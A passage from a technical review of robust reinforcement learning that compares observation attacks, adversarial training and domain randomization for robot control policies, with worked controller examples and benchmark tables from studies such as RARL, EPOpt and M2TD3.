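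If the buffer held true states, ordinary updates would never correct this choice, however often the agent fell off the narrow bridge. Each fall would lower the value of steering wrongly, but the value of the narrow bridge would stay at 10, because the rule calculates it as if the agent will steer correctly next time.

According to the supplement, the new rule converges with probability 1 if there are finitely many states and actions, the step sizes shrink suitably, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. However, the proof has a gap because it relies on the target changing by less than the Q-values do, which is true for ordinary Q-learning but not for the new rule.

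Suppose two actions have Q-values of 1.00 and 0.99 at some false observation. A change of 0.02 in either value can reverse their order, and the attacker can then use that observation to make the agent take the other action. If the two actions are worth 10 and 0 in the true state, the target falls by almost 10. The rule may still work in practice, but the proof doesn't establish that it converges.

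This rule probably doesn't explain the heat maps, because the neural network training algorithms in the supplement still use the ordinary DDQN and DDPG updates.

### Robustness to false readings can require a different policy

Even a perfect defence against observation attacks need not help with changed physics. The scalar controller, with x′ = 1.2x + bu, is simple enough to show this exactly. Let an attacker add an error e of at most ε to each reading, so that the policy acts on x + e. With the default actuator strength b = 1, the state follows

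$$x' = (1.2 - k)\,x - k\,e$$

If the loop is stable, the largest deviation from zero that the attacker can sustain is kε/(1 − |1.2 − k|). This reaches its minimum of 1.2ε at k = 1.2, so the best gain against false readings is also the best gain without an attacker.

Handling changed physics requires a different gain. If b can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 2.5, the loop is stable across the whole range only for gains between 0.80 and 0.88. A policy with k = 0.85 meets this condition, although an attacker who perturbs its observations can sustain a slightly larger deviation of 1.31ε. Retraining this policy perfectly against observation attacks would raise k to 1.2, making the loop unstable for every b above 1.83.

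A neural network can respond to its inputs in many more ways than a controller with a single gain, so some network policies may be robust to both false readings and changed physics. But the example shows that robustness to false readings does not guarantee robustness to changed physics.

### Changed physics as a displaced next state

*Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a different argument that does connect the two kinds of perturbation. A change in physics affects the policy only by leading to a different next state than it would have reached in training. Guarding against all next states near the expected one should therefore guard against many changes in physics, without having to specify which masses or frictions might change.

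The displacement has to be real, however. If s̃ is a false observation, the action still takes effect in the true state s, so the value is Q(s, π(s̃)). If the robot has been displaced to s̃, it observes its true state, and the value is Q(s̃, π(s̃)).

The earlier one-dimensional robot shows how much this matters. Its value was Q(s, a) = −s² − (s + a)², its policy was π(s) = −0.9s, and its true state was s = 1, where the value is −1.010:

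| Perturbation | Value for s̃ = 0.9 | Value for s̃ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| False observation, Q(s, π(s̃)) | −1.036 | −1.000 |
| Real displacement, Q(s̃, π(s̃)) | −0.818 | −1.222 |

The harmful direction for a false observation is the helpful one for a displacement, and vice versa. The error that Zhang and colleagues found in the DDPG attack is therefore an error only for false observations. The gradient that Pattanaik and colleagues printed points towards 1.1, which is the harmful direction for a displacement. Their retraining still couldn't prepare an agent for displacements, because the robot never actually moved to the false state.

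Kuang and colleagues put the displacement into the learning target. In place of the value of the next state, they use the lowest value within a small box around it, in which each state variable may differ by up to ε. Searching every box would be slow, so they approximate the value as linear inside it:

$$\min_{\tilde{s} \in B_\epsilon(s)} V(\tilde{s}) \approx V(s) - \epsilon\,\lVert \nabla_s V(s) \rVert_1$$

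Here V(s) is the critic's value for the policy's own action in s. The penalty is large where a small displacement would sharply reduce V. For the robot above with ε = 0.1, the formula gives −1.010 − 0.1 × 2.02 = −1.212, close to the exact value of −1.222. The method applies the penalty when training both the critic and the actor.

The box matches a worst case over physics only under certain conditions. Kuang and colleagues measure a change in the transition function by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the change moves the next state on average. If transitions are deterministic, limiting this distance limits how far the next state can move, so the two objectives are the same.

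With random transitions, the targets can differ. A change that sends the robot one unit off course in 1% of cases has an average displacement of only 0.01, but a box of that size doesn't contain the bad outcome. Kuang and colleagues show that the targets also agree if the value function is convex, but this is a strong assumption, and a value function that peaks at a goal, like the robot's, is concave.

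A box of fixed size is also only a rough model of real changes in physics, because their effect can depend on the state. If the actuator in the scalar controller weakens from 1 to 0.9 and k = 1.1, the next state shifts by 0.11 when x = 1 and by 0.011 when x = 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the box would be too small in the first case and larger than necessary in the second.

Kuang and colleagues tested the method by adding it to SAC on Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and a double pendulum on a cart. They set ε to 0.005, with observations scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They chose this value by a grid search on Hopper, so the other three tasks are a cleaner test. Each point in their results averages 160 episodes from five seeds.

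The new policies kept more of their return than ordinary SAC when mass or friction changed, and they did almost as well as SAC at the default physics. In most tasks, they also outperformed policies trained against an adversary that perturbed their actions. Performance got worse at ε = 0.01 or more. The extra gradient calculation made training about 32% slower.

Kuang and colleagues also compared the method with domain randomization, which trains a policy on randomly varied physics. They varied either mass or friction during training and then changed the other in the test. The randomized policies did poorly, while the new method performed well when either constant changed. This comparison favours the new method, since a developer who expected both constants to change would randomize both.

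These results show that protection against small changes in state can transfer to changes in physics when the learning target includes a term for it. They don't explain the heat maps of Pattanaik and colleagues, whose updates had no such term. Kuang and colleagues also warn that methods for observation errors may not suit changes in physics.

### The missing controls

The most useful addition to the 2017 experiment would be a group of agents retrained with random noise of the same size. If they improved as much as the adversarially trained agents, the adversary would be unnecessary. This is plausible for Hopper and HalfCheetah, where the attack used a flawed gradient and may often have found few or no harmful perturbations. Another group could receive accurate observations but occasionally take a bad action. If the gain comes from exploration, these agents should improve too.

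Pattanaik and colleagues also don't report attacking the retrained agents again, so we don't know whether the agents learned to resist the perturbation they trained on. If they performed better under changed physics but remained as vulnerable to the attack as before, exploration would better explain the improvement. Even resistance to the same attack would not prove the agents robust, because similar defences later failed against stronger attacks.

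The size of the gains is hard to judge because, without tables, readers have to estimate returns from the colours of the maps. The maps also don't show how much the four seeds differed. Four seeds are few for algorithms as variable as DDPG, so a gain in one region of a map may be partly luck. Averaging over seeds was still better than comparing the best of several agents, which Pattanaik and colleagues criticize Mandlekar and colleagues for doing.

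In both 2017 and 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues left the theoretical relationship between the attacks and robustness to changes in environment parameters for future work.

### Transfer in a recent benchmark

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *RobustRLlib*. They trained 20 algorithms, 14 of them designed for robustness, and tested them under 220 perturbations, with five seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On average, the robust methods scored higher than the standard ones, by 10.3 points at the mildest level of perturbation and 5.1 at the most severe.

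They also tested 14 robust and two standard methods on each kind of perturbation separately. SAC with domain randomization did best under changed physics. ATLA-SA-PPO, a PPO variant that trains against a learned observation adversary and has a memory of past observations, did best under false observations. It also did best when the perturbation altered the agent's actions, which for the policy amounts to a change in the physics. Some transfer from observation training therefore seems real, though it wasn't enough for ATLA-SA-PPO to do best when the physics itself changed.

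Chen and colleagues then tested ATLA-SA-PPO under several kinds of perturbation in Hopper and in Pusher, a task in which a robot arm moves an object. Changed physics hurt performance most in both. The sizes of the perturbations aren't comparable, so this doesn't prove that observation training transfers badly. The ranking of the methods also depends partly on whether they build on SAC or PPO.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a compatible conclusion from published benchmarks and their own grid-world experiments. The ranking of the methods depended on which part of the system changed, and no method was best in every case. External forces are a more natural way to train for changed physics than false observations, because they act on the robot's true state. Nakanishi and colleagues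 note that training against such forces also improves performance when friction and mass change.

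## Training on varied or adversarial physics

The most direct way to prepare a policy for changed physics is to vary the physics during training. Training methods differ mainly in how they choose new values of the environment parameters μ for each episode. Domain randomization draws the values at random. Adversarial methods search for values, or apply forces, that lower the policy's return. The search takes extra computation and adds settings to tune, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better policies than training on random physics.

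### What random physics does to a simple controller

Domain randomization adds one step to ordinary training. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws μ from a range ℳ that the developer has chosen. The policy usually doesn't receive μ as an input, so it has to find one behaviour that works well on average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim U(\mathcal{M})}\left[\eta(\pi, \mu)\right]$$

Here U means that every value in the range is equally likely.

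The scalar controller from the earlier sections is simple enough to compare this objective with the worst case exactly. Its state follows x′ = (1.2 − bk)x, where b is the actuator's strength and k is the policy's gain. Suppose that b can lie anywhere between 0.25 and 2.5. As long as k keeps the loop stable over the whole range, the average cost is

$$\frac{\text{artanh}(1.2 - 0.25k) + \text{artanh}(2.5k - 1.2)}{2.25\,k}$$

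which is lowest at about k = 0.85. The worst-case cost is lowest where both ends of the range are equally bad, at k = 0.87.

| Choice of b in training | Best gain k | Cost at b = 1 | Average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Random | 0.85 | 1.14 | 2.17 | 40.3 |
| Worst case | 0.87 | 1.12 | 2.39 | 27.8 |

Varying b at all accounts for nearly all of the change in the gain. Having an adversary choose b, instead of choosing it at random, moves the gain by another 0.02, which lowers the worst cost by about 31% and raises the average cost by about 10%.

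This example suits randomization because the penalty for instability has no limit, so even rare failures dominate the average. A hopper that falls loses only a few thousand points, so randomization can favour a policy like the fast one in the invented hopper example, which had the highest average despite falling with the heaviest torso. An adversary can help most in cases like the hopper's, where a small part of the range is much harder than the rest.

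### Learning only from the worst episodes

EPOpt, which Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, still draws the physics at random but learns only from the episodes that went badly:

1. Run L episodes with the current policy, each with newly drawn physics.
2. Sort them by return and keep the worst fraction ε.
3. Update the policy on those episodes with an ordinary algorithm such as TRPO or PPO.

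The objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average return over the worst fraction ε of physics settings. With ε = 1 it covers every setting, so the method is plain domain randomization. The selection of the worst settings is only approximate, because each setting gets a single episode. An unlucky start can put an easy setting in the worst fraction, and a lucky run can keep a hard one out.

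Packer and colleagues tested this method on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot, Pendulum, Hopper and HalfCheetah, using the Roboschool versions of the last two. They trained PPO and A2C, another on-policy actor-critic method, with and without EPOpt. Each task had a default version as well as the inner and outer ranges described earlier. They trained each agent for 15,000 episodes, tested it on 1,000, and repeated the whole experiment five times. EPOpt collected 100 episodes per update, using all of them for the first 100 updates and only the worst 10 after that.

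These are the average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent, for networks without memory:

| Training method | Default physics | Inner range | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| A2C with EPOpt | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

In the first two columns, agents trained and tested on the same version of each task. Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms generalize better than specialized ones. But an ordinary algorithm that trains on the inner range uses domain randomization, so their main comparison is between training on random physics and training on only the worst share of it.

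The result of that comparison depends on the algorithm. EPOpt improved PPO by about 15 points on the inner range and gave the best score in the table. But it made A2C mostly fail to learn even the default tasks, and when PPO used a network with memory, EPOpt reduced its inner-range score from 41.0 to 15.4.

Results differed just as much between tasks. On Cart-Pole, A2C succeeded in every test episode on the inner range, so a harder training method could not improve on it. There was more room for improvement on Hopper, where PPO succeeded in 85.5% of episodes with default physics but in far fewer on the inner range. EPOpt about doubled PPO's success rate there. EPOpt also helped PPO on HalfCheetah and Pendulum, but it made PPO worse on Cart-Pole, Mountain Car and Acrobot.

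Packer and colleagues infer that EPOpt needs continuous actions because the three tasks it helped all have them. Two of the failures, on Mountain Car and Acrobot, may instead come from the rewards. Every Mountain Car episode that misses the flag returns −200. If the ten worst episodes all missed it, their returns are identical, so PPO can't use them to favor better actions. Acrobot has the same kind of reward, but Cart-Pole doesn't, so its result needs a different explanation.

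The extrapolation column is less informative about this question because it is a geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from agents that trained only on default physics. With just one setting to train on, EPOpt can only select episodes with unlucky starts or actions.

Packer and colleagues also tried RL², which gives the policy a memory that lasts across two episodes so that it can work out the current mass or friction and adjust. RL² reached 99.8% on Pendulum's inner range but averaged only 46.3% with A2C and 29.9% with PPO, because in most tasks it never learned a working policy.

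### Letting a gradient pick the physics

Mandlekar and colleagues choose the physics with a gradient. Their method, Adversarially Robust Policy Learning (ARPL), needs some function of μ to differentiate. They therefore add the constants to the policy's input, which becomes [s, μ], and use the squared length of the policy's average action m as the attacker's loss:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\nabla_\mu \lVert m_\theta(s, \mu) \rVert_2^2$$

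Training then works like this:

1. At the start of an episode, draw each constant at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times its default value.
2. Add δ, which moves the constants towards values at which the policy acts more forcefully, and keep the result within the same limits.
3. At each later step, repeat this with probability φ, so that masses and frictions can change in mid-episode.
4. After a batch of episodes, update the policy with TRPO.

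The probability φ rises from 0 to 0.5 over 2,000 training iterations, increasing every 200 iterations. Mandlekar and colleagues found that agents needed to learn the task with few changes before they could cope with frequent ones.

They chose this loss because large actions can make a robot unstable. But large actions can also be the correct response. Suppose the scalar controller receives b as an input and uses u = −1.2x/b. The squared action is 1.44x²/b², so the attack lowers b. This policy still brings x to zero in one step for every positive b, so the attack does no harm.

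The experiment compared adversarial agents, trained on physics perturbed using the gradient, with agents trained on random physics and nominal agents trained on the default physics. Across different values of mass and friction, both the adversarial and the random agents were much more robust than the nominal ones. The adversarial agents tended to earn somewhat more reward than the random ones, but Mandlekar and colleagues write that it is "not clear" whether adversarial training on the physics brings a substantial benefit.

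The design makes a small difference between the groups likely because the adversarial agents also began with a random draw. Both groups therefore trained on widely varying physics and differed only in the added δ. The scalar controller shows a similar pattern, improving a lot when the physics varied and a little when the worst values were chosen.

Measurements of control effort, the mean squared size of the actions, also fit this explanation. Mandlekar and colleagues expected robust agents to use less effort. In the inverted pendulum task, effort fell from 1.413 for the nominal agent to 0.028 for the random agent and 0.015 for the adversarial agent. In Walker2d, it fell from 15.2 to 9.2 for the random agent and 8.7 for the adversarial agent. Random physics alone thus produced more than 90% of the adversarial agent's drop in both tasks. In Hopper, the adversarial agent used more than twice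 the effort of the nominal one, so low effort is not necessary for robustness.

Two features of the experiment limit how far these results apply to a real robot. Mandlekar and colleagues acknowledge that ARPL's policy takes the true mass and friction as inputs, and a real robot rarely has these values. They also trained 15 agents of each type and reported only the one with the best learning curve, because many runs went badly. Even if only one run in five produced a good agent, 15 runs would have a more than 96% chance of producing at least one. A developer who trains only one agent would usually get a worse result than the published one.

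Training on gradient-based perturbations did work better than training on random ones in some tests when the perturbations displaced the pendulum's true state instead of changing its physics. Agents trained on gradient-based displacements withstood random displacements at every frequency tested, while agents trained on random displacements got worse as the displacements became more frequent. But the agent trained on random displacements did better when adversarial displacements were more frequent than in training.

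### Training against an opponent that pushes

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto and colleagues leave the constants at their defaults during training and have a second network, the opponent, apply forces to the robot's body.

A force can imitate a change in mass. If a body of mass m carries an extra mass Δ and its leg pushes up with force F, then

$$(m+\Delta)\,a = F - (m+\Delta)\,g \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m\,a = F - mg - \Delta\,(a+g)$$

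where a is the upward acceleration and g is gravity. The heavier body moves exactly as the original would if something pulled it down with a force of Δ(a + g). For a hopper's torso of 3.53 kg with 20% added, that is about 6.9 newtons at rest and nothing in free fall. The opponent therefore has to observe the robot's motion and vary its force to match. The imitation is only rough in RARL's Hopper task, since the opponent pushes on the foot and the test changes the mass of the torso.

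The opponent's reward is the negative of the policy's, so the two play a zero-sum game:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where ν is the opponent's policy. Training alternates between the players:

1. Hold the opponent fixed and train the policy against it for several iterations.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the opponent to lower its reward.
3. Repeat.

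Both networks learn with TRPO. In Hopper, the trained opponent pushed back horizontally while the robot was in the air and lifted the foot when it touched the ground, which reduced its grip.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with different random seeds, so their averages are far more reliable than a best-of-15 result. In HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, policies trained with RARL had higher average returns than ordinary TRPO policies and varied less between runs, even when tested with default physics and no opponent. They also kept more of their return when the torso's mass or the friction changed.

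The comparison lacks a group trained with random forces of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the opponent's learning and how much from training with any forces at all. RARL's policies were also better under the default physics, so part of their lead elsewhere may come from greater skill, as in the heat maps of Pattanaik and colleagues. Nakanishi and colleagues describe the resulting policies as empirically robust but without theoretical guarantees.

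### Searching for bad physics through the critic

Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* that RARL's alternation can fail to converge. For example, if the scalar controller starts at k = 1.2, the worst b is 2.5, and the best response to that is k = 0.48. The push is then too weak when b = 0.25, so the opponent switches to that value. The best response is now k = 4.8, which fails badly at b = 2.5, so the opponent switches back. The gain keeps jumping between 0.48 and 4.8 and never reaches 0.87. Stopping each phase early makes the jumps smaller, but the policy still trains against an opponent that keeps changing.

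Their method, M2TD3, keeps several candidates for the worst physics and updates them together with the policy. It builds on TD3, and its critic Q(s, a, μ) takes the constants as an input while the policy does not. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} Q\left(s_i,\ \pi_\theta(s_i),\ \hat{\mu}_k\right)$$

where s₁ to s_M are states from the replay buffer and μ̂₁ to μ̂₅ are the five candidates. The training loop has these steps:

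1. Draw μ for the next episode, uniformly from the whole range at first and later from around the candidates.
2. Store μ with every transition and train the critic on the stored data.
3. Use the critic to find the candidate under which the policy's actions have the lowest average value.
4. Change the policy slightly to raise this value, and change that candidate slightly to lower it.
5. Replace any candidate that is too close to another or is rarely the worst.

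Using several candidates prevents the jumping in the example, because the policy has to cope with both b = 0.25 and b = 2.5 if the list contains both. In an inverted pendulum task with a variable pole mass, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

Tanabe and colleagues compared M2TD3 with domain randomization, using TD3 for both. They built 19 tasks from six MuJoCo robots, varying one to three physical constants in each, and trained ten policies per method on each task. They tested ten values of each constant, for up to 1,000 combinations per task, and ran 30 episodes at each combination. The table shows seven of the tasks. "Worst" is the lowest average return at any combination tested.

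| Task | Worst, M2TD3 | Worst, randomization | Average, M2TD3 | Average, randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum 1 | **822** | 318 | **966** | 932 |
| Ant 2 | **4,130** | 1,640 | 5,440 | **6,320** |
| Hopper 1 | **621** | 528 | **2,680** | 2,570 |
| Walker 1 | **2,830** | 2,190 | **3,700** | 3,590 |
| HalfCheetah 1 | 3,140 | **3,190** | 3,890 | **5,930** |
| Small HalfCheetah 1 | 5,270 | **6,760** | 6,000 | **8,110** |
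| Small Hopper 1 | 2,880 | **3,420** | 2,960 | **3,440** |

M2TD3 had the higher worst-case return in 13 of the 19 tasks, while randomization had the higher average return in 13. M2TD3 led in worst-case return by more than two standard errors in seven tasks, and randomization did so only in Small HalfCheetah.

The pendulum result is the clearest case of a small hard region. The randomized policy worked over most of the range but did badly at the lightest pole masses, which hardly lowered its average return. In Small Hopper, the randomized policy's worst return was within 1% of its average, so there was no hard region for an adversary to find. M2TD3's average return was still about 14% lower than the randomized policy's there, probably because, as Tanabe and colleagues suggest, optimizing a worst case is less stable than optimizing an average. In HalfCheetah 1, M2TD3's average return was a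 third lower, with no improvement in the worst case.

The underlying algorithm mattered at least as much as the adversary. Tanabe and colleagues also built their method on DDPG, the older algorithm that TD3 refines. This version had a lower worst-case return than randomization with TD3 in 12 of the 19 tasks, so switching from TD3 to DDPG could lower the return by more than the adversary raised it.

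This also affects how to read their results for RARL, which they built on DDPG and adapted to pick physical constants instead of forces. RARL did much worse than randomization, but the two used different algorithms. The fair comparison is with the DDPG version of their own method, which had a higher worst-case return than RARL in all 19 tasks. It also beat M3DDPG, which assumes the worst physics at every step, in 17 of them. M3DDPG's policies prepared for a mass that changes from step to step, which made them too cautious for a mass that stays fixed.

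The evidence so far supports randomization as the default, and an adversary when worst-case performance matters and part of the range is much harder than the rest. The RobustRLlib results described earlier also support randomization as the default. However, experiments by Kuang and colleagues showed that randomization protects only against changes in the constants it varies.

### How strong the adversary should be

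An adversary that is too strong removes the differences in return that a policy learns from. In Mountain Car, an adversary allowed to make the engine too weak for the climb would make every episode return −200, and the agent would learn nothing. An adversary that is too weak hardly affects training. The right strength differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves.

Training against a modestly stronger attacker can lower an agent's score when there is no attack. In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while an attacker altered the two numbers that control its engines. The weaker attacker could change the two numbers by a total of 1. The stronger one had an L2 budget of 1, which also allows changes of 0.71 to both at once. Without an attack, agents trained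 with no attacker scored 2.21, as did those trained against the weaker attacker, while those trained against the stronger one scored 1.74. Tan and colleagues did not test either adversarially trained group on changed physics.

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, measured the trade-off for changed physics. Their opponent proposes an action ā, and the robot carries out a mixture of it and the policy's action a:

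$$a_{\text{mix}} = (1-\epsilon)\,a + \epsilon\,\bar{a}$$

With ε = 0.2, the return at default physics fell significantly in Hopper and HalfCheetah, but the policies kept a larger share of their return in most test environments with a changed mass. With ε = 0.01, the default return did not fall, and robustness improved less. Between these values, the default return generally but not steadily fell as ε rose, so finding a good setting takes several training runs per task.

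Their remedy, A2P, adjusts ε during training. It measures the distance d between the two proposed actions and compares it with a moving average d̄:

$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + c\ \text{sgn}(\bar{d} - d)\ \sigma\left(|\bar{d} - d|\right)$$

Here c is a step size and σ is presumably the sigmoid, though the paper doesn't define it. The formula raises ε when the opponent's action is closer to the policy's than usual. Liu and colleagues write that they do the opposite, weakening the attack when the actions are close. The formula makes more sense, because the mixture moves the action by ε times d, so raising ε as d falls keeps the disturbance steadier.

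They added A2P to SAC and tested it on 121 combinations of mass and friction in each of four MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds. It earned more reward than ordinary SAC and SAC trained with a fixed ε, especially in Hopper and Walker2d. It also did better than SAC trained with a randomly chosen ε. None of the comparison agents trained on random physics, so the experiment doesn't show whether A2P is better than domain randomization.

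One of their own checks casts doubt on the adaptive rule. The moving average starts at zero and is updated by d̄ ← βd̄ + (1 − β)d. With β = 1 it stays at zero, so ε can only fall and training drifts towards ordinary SAC. In Hopper, agents trained with β = 1 still scored 2,972 without an attack and 2,566 under an observation attack, compared with 3,043 and 2,621 for the recommended β = 0.5. These differences are negligible next to the standard deviations, which ranged from about 480 to 810. The check used false observations, and the rule may matter more when the physics changes.

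In their reward-preserving attacks, Schott and colleagues set the attack strength separately for each state. As described earlier, they allow an attack only if the agent can still recover a fraction α of the gap between the worst and the nominal value. A critic estimates the return for each state and attack strength, using a slightly older copy of the policy. The attacker then searches 40 strengths, each 25% smaller than the last, for the largest that meets the α condition.

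The attack strength is random, usually below this limit but occasionally above it so that the critic also gets data on strong attacks. An agent therefore usually faces weaker attacks on a narrow bridge than on open ground, where mistakes are easy to correct.

The fraction α also determines how much nominal performance a plan can lose for the sake of safety. Roughly, a safer plan is better when its gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times its loss in the nominal case. In the invented example from the beginning of the report, the cautious hopper scored 1,600 points less than the fast one at the default mass and 1,100 more at the heaviest, so it is the better choice only if α is below about 0.41.

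Schott and colleagues continued training a SAC agent on HalfCheetah for 30 million steps, with three seeds. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths made agents robust across a wider range, but the agent trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward at every strength tested and without an attack.

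Here an adaptive adversary did beat random choice, but the attacks changed only the observations. Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the physics of such robots to future work, but they altered the transitions in a small grid world. There, an agent using ordinary worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal because the path ran past penalty squares. With α = 0.3, the agent took the path and reached the goal.

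### From simulated to real robots

The results above all come from simulators, and Mandlekar and colleagues list testing ARPL on a real robot as a next step. A real robot can differ from its simulator in ways that varying mass and friction does not cover, such as motor delays or flexible joints.

Shi and colleagues reported in 2024 that sequences of small, deliberately chosen disturbances could cause state-of-the-art walking controllers for four-legged robots to fail, in simulation and on a real robot. They then used the attacks to make a controller more robust. Developers commonly train such controllers with domain randomization, so the failures suggest that random training can leave weaknesses that a targeted search can find.

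## Re-testing adversarially trained policies with stronger attacks

Pattanaik and colleagues never reported attacking their agents again after retraining them. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained agents in a similar way and attacked them with stronger methods. On Hopper, the adversarially trained agents did worse under attack than normally trained ones. Better defences followed, but their measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used.

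### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang and colleagues model observation attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which adds an attacker ν to an ordinary MDP. The attacker replaces each true state s with a false observation ν(s) from an allowed set B(s). The policy chooses an action based on ν(s), but the action takes effect in s.

Against a fixed policy, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker's actions are the false observations, and the attacker's reward is −r whenever the agent earns r. The policy and the physics together form the attacker's environment. The lowest value that the attacker can force satisfies

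$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\hat{s}) \sum_{s'} P(s'\,|\,s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The V(s′) on the right already includes the damage from later attacks, so the solution accounts for the whole episode, unlike myopic attacks that use ordinary Q-values. When the states fit in a small table, repeating this update gives the exact worst case. In a task like Hopper, the attacker has to train a network instead, and a better attacker might lower the return further.

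### A task without a best robust policy

The defender's problem is harder, because a best policy may not exist. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states and two actions. In S1, action A2 earns 1 point and moves the agent to S2, while A1 earns nothing and keeps it in S1. In S2 and S3, A1 earns 1 point and keeps the agent where it is, while A2 earns nothing and moves it from S2 to S3 or from S3 to S1. The printed list of transitions differs slightly, but this version gives the published values. The attacker can make any state look like any other to the agent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

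| Policy | From S1, attacked | From S2, attacked | From S3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 in S1, A1 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | **100** | **100** |
| Always A2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Either action at random | **50** | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row is the best one without an attack, with a value of 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker can always make it choose the wrong action. The random policy ignores its observations, so false ones can't hurt it. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but that isn't true under this attack.

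No policy can match both the 100 from S2 and the 50 from S1. Since the attacker could show it any state, a policy can be sure of 100 from S2 only if it always chooses A1, but then it never leaves S1.

This result concerns policies that are best from every state at once. If episodes start in each state equally often, always choosing A1 averages 67 and the random policy averages 50, so a designer who knows the starting states can still rank policies. Zhang and colleagues also suggest using policies that remember past observations, which their theorem doesn't cover.

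### Stronger attacks in plain steps

Pattanaik's attack relies on the critic from the agent's training, and that critic may be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues built two attacks that don't need it.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the false observation that changes the policy's action most. It needs only the policy network, but a large change in action isn't always harmful. In the earlier example of a robot near a target line, readings of 0.9 and 1.1 change the action equally, so MAD rates them as equally good attacks, although only the lower reading is harmful.

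The Robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic for the finished policy:

1. Freeze the policy, run it without an attack and record what happens.
2. Train a Q-function to predict the returns of this policy, with a penalty if a slight change in the action changes the prediction a lot.
3. At each step of the test, move the observation in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), where s is the true state and ŝ the false observation.
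4. Repeat with several penalty weights and keep the most damaging critic.

The penalty matters because a critic that isn't smooth gives the attacker a useless gradient. On Hopper, the attack cut an ordinary PPO agent's return to 2,757 without the penalty and to 779 with it. On Humanoid, however, the attack did more damage without the penalty, cutting the return to 716, compared with 1,036 with it. Both versions are still myopic because the new critic predicts the return the agent would get if no further attacks followed.

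A learned adversary removes this limitation by solving the attacker's decision problem directly. A second network receives the true state and outputs a perturbation within the budget, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO or SAC trains this network while the agent's policy stays frozen. This basic version is known as SA-RL.

SA-RL must output a number for every observed variable, or 111 numbers for the four-legged Ant. Sun and colleagues' PA-AD attack needs only 8, one for each of Ant's torques. Its network chooses a direction in which to push the agent's action, and a gradient calculation then finds a false observation that pushes the action that way.

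### What happened to the retrained agents

Zhang and colleagues ran random noise, the critic attack, MAD, Robust Sarsa and a mixture of the last two against their agents. Each observed number could change by up to 0.075, roughly in units of its standard deviation. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG in the table are their own defence, in the version that searches for perturbations by noisy gradient steps. These are the average returns on Hopper:

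| Agent | No attack | Critic attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| PPO, half of training steps attacked | 174 | 69 | 42 | 49 | 42 |
| SA-PPO | 3,523 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 | **1,403** |
| DDPG | 3,302 | 2,504 | 2,745 | 606 | 606 |
| DDPG, half of training steps attacked | 2,694 | 1,789 | 1,497 | 41 | 41 |
| DDPG, all training steps attacked | 973 | 62 | 56 | 24 | 24 |
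| SA-DDPG | 3,068 | 2,899 | 3,093 | 1,729 | **1,609** |

The adversarially trained PPO agent hardly learned the task. Its return without an attack is 174, while a hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000, so the agent falls over early. Its return of 42 under attack therefore reflects failed training more than a lack of robustness. The attack used in training may have caused this failure, because it relied on state values, a poor substitute for the Q-function that PPO lacks.

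The DDPG agent trained with attacks on half its steps did learn to hop, but it scored lower than ordinary DDPG under every attack. Under the critic attack, the kind used in its training, it scored 1,789, compared with 2,504 for the ordinary agent. Robust Sarsa reduced its score to 41. One unlucky training run probably doesn't explain these results, because Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per method and reported the one with the median result.

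The DDPG agent trained with attacks on every step scored 973 in all 50 unattacked episodes, probably because it had learned to stand still.

Adversarial training that attacked half the steps also lowered DDPG's worst return on Ant and an inverted pendulum. It slightly raised the worst return on Walker2d and Reacher, a robot-arm task, but the gains were much smaller than the variation between episodes.

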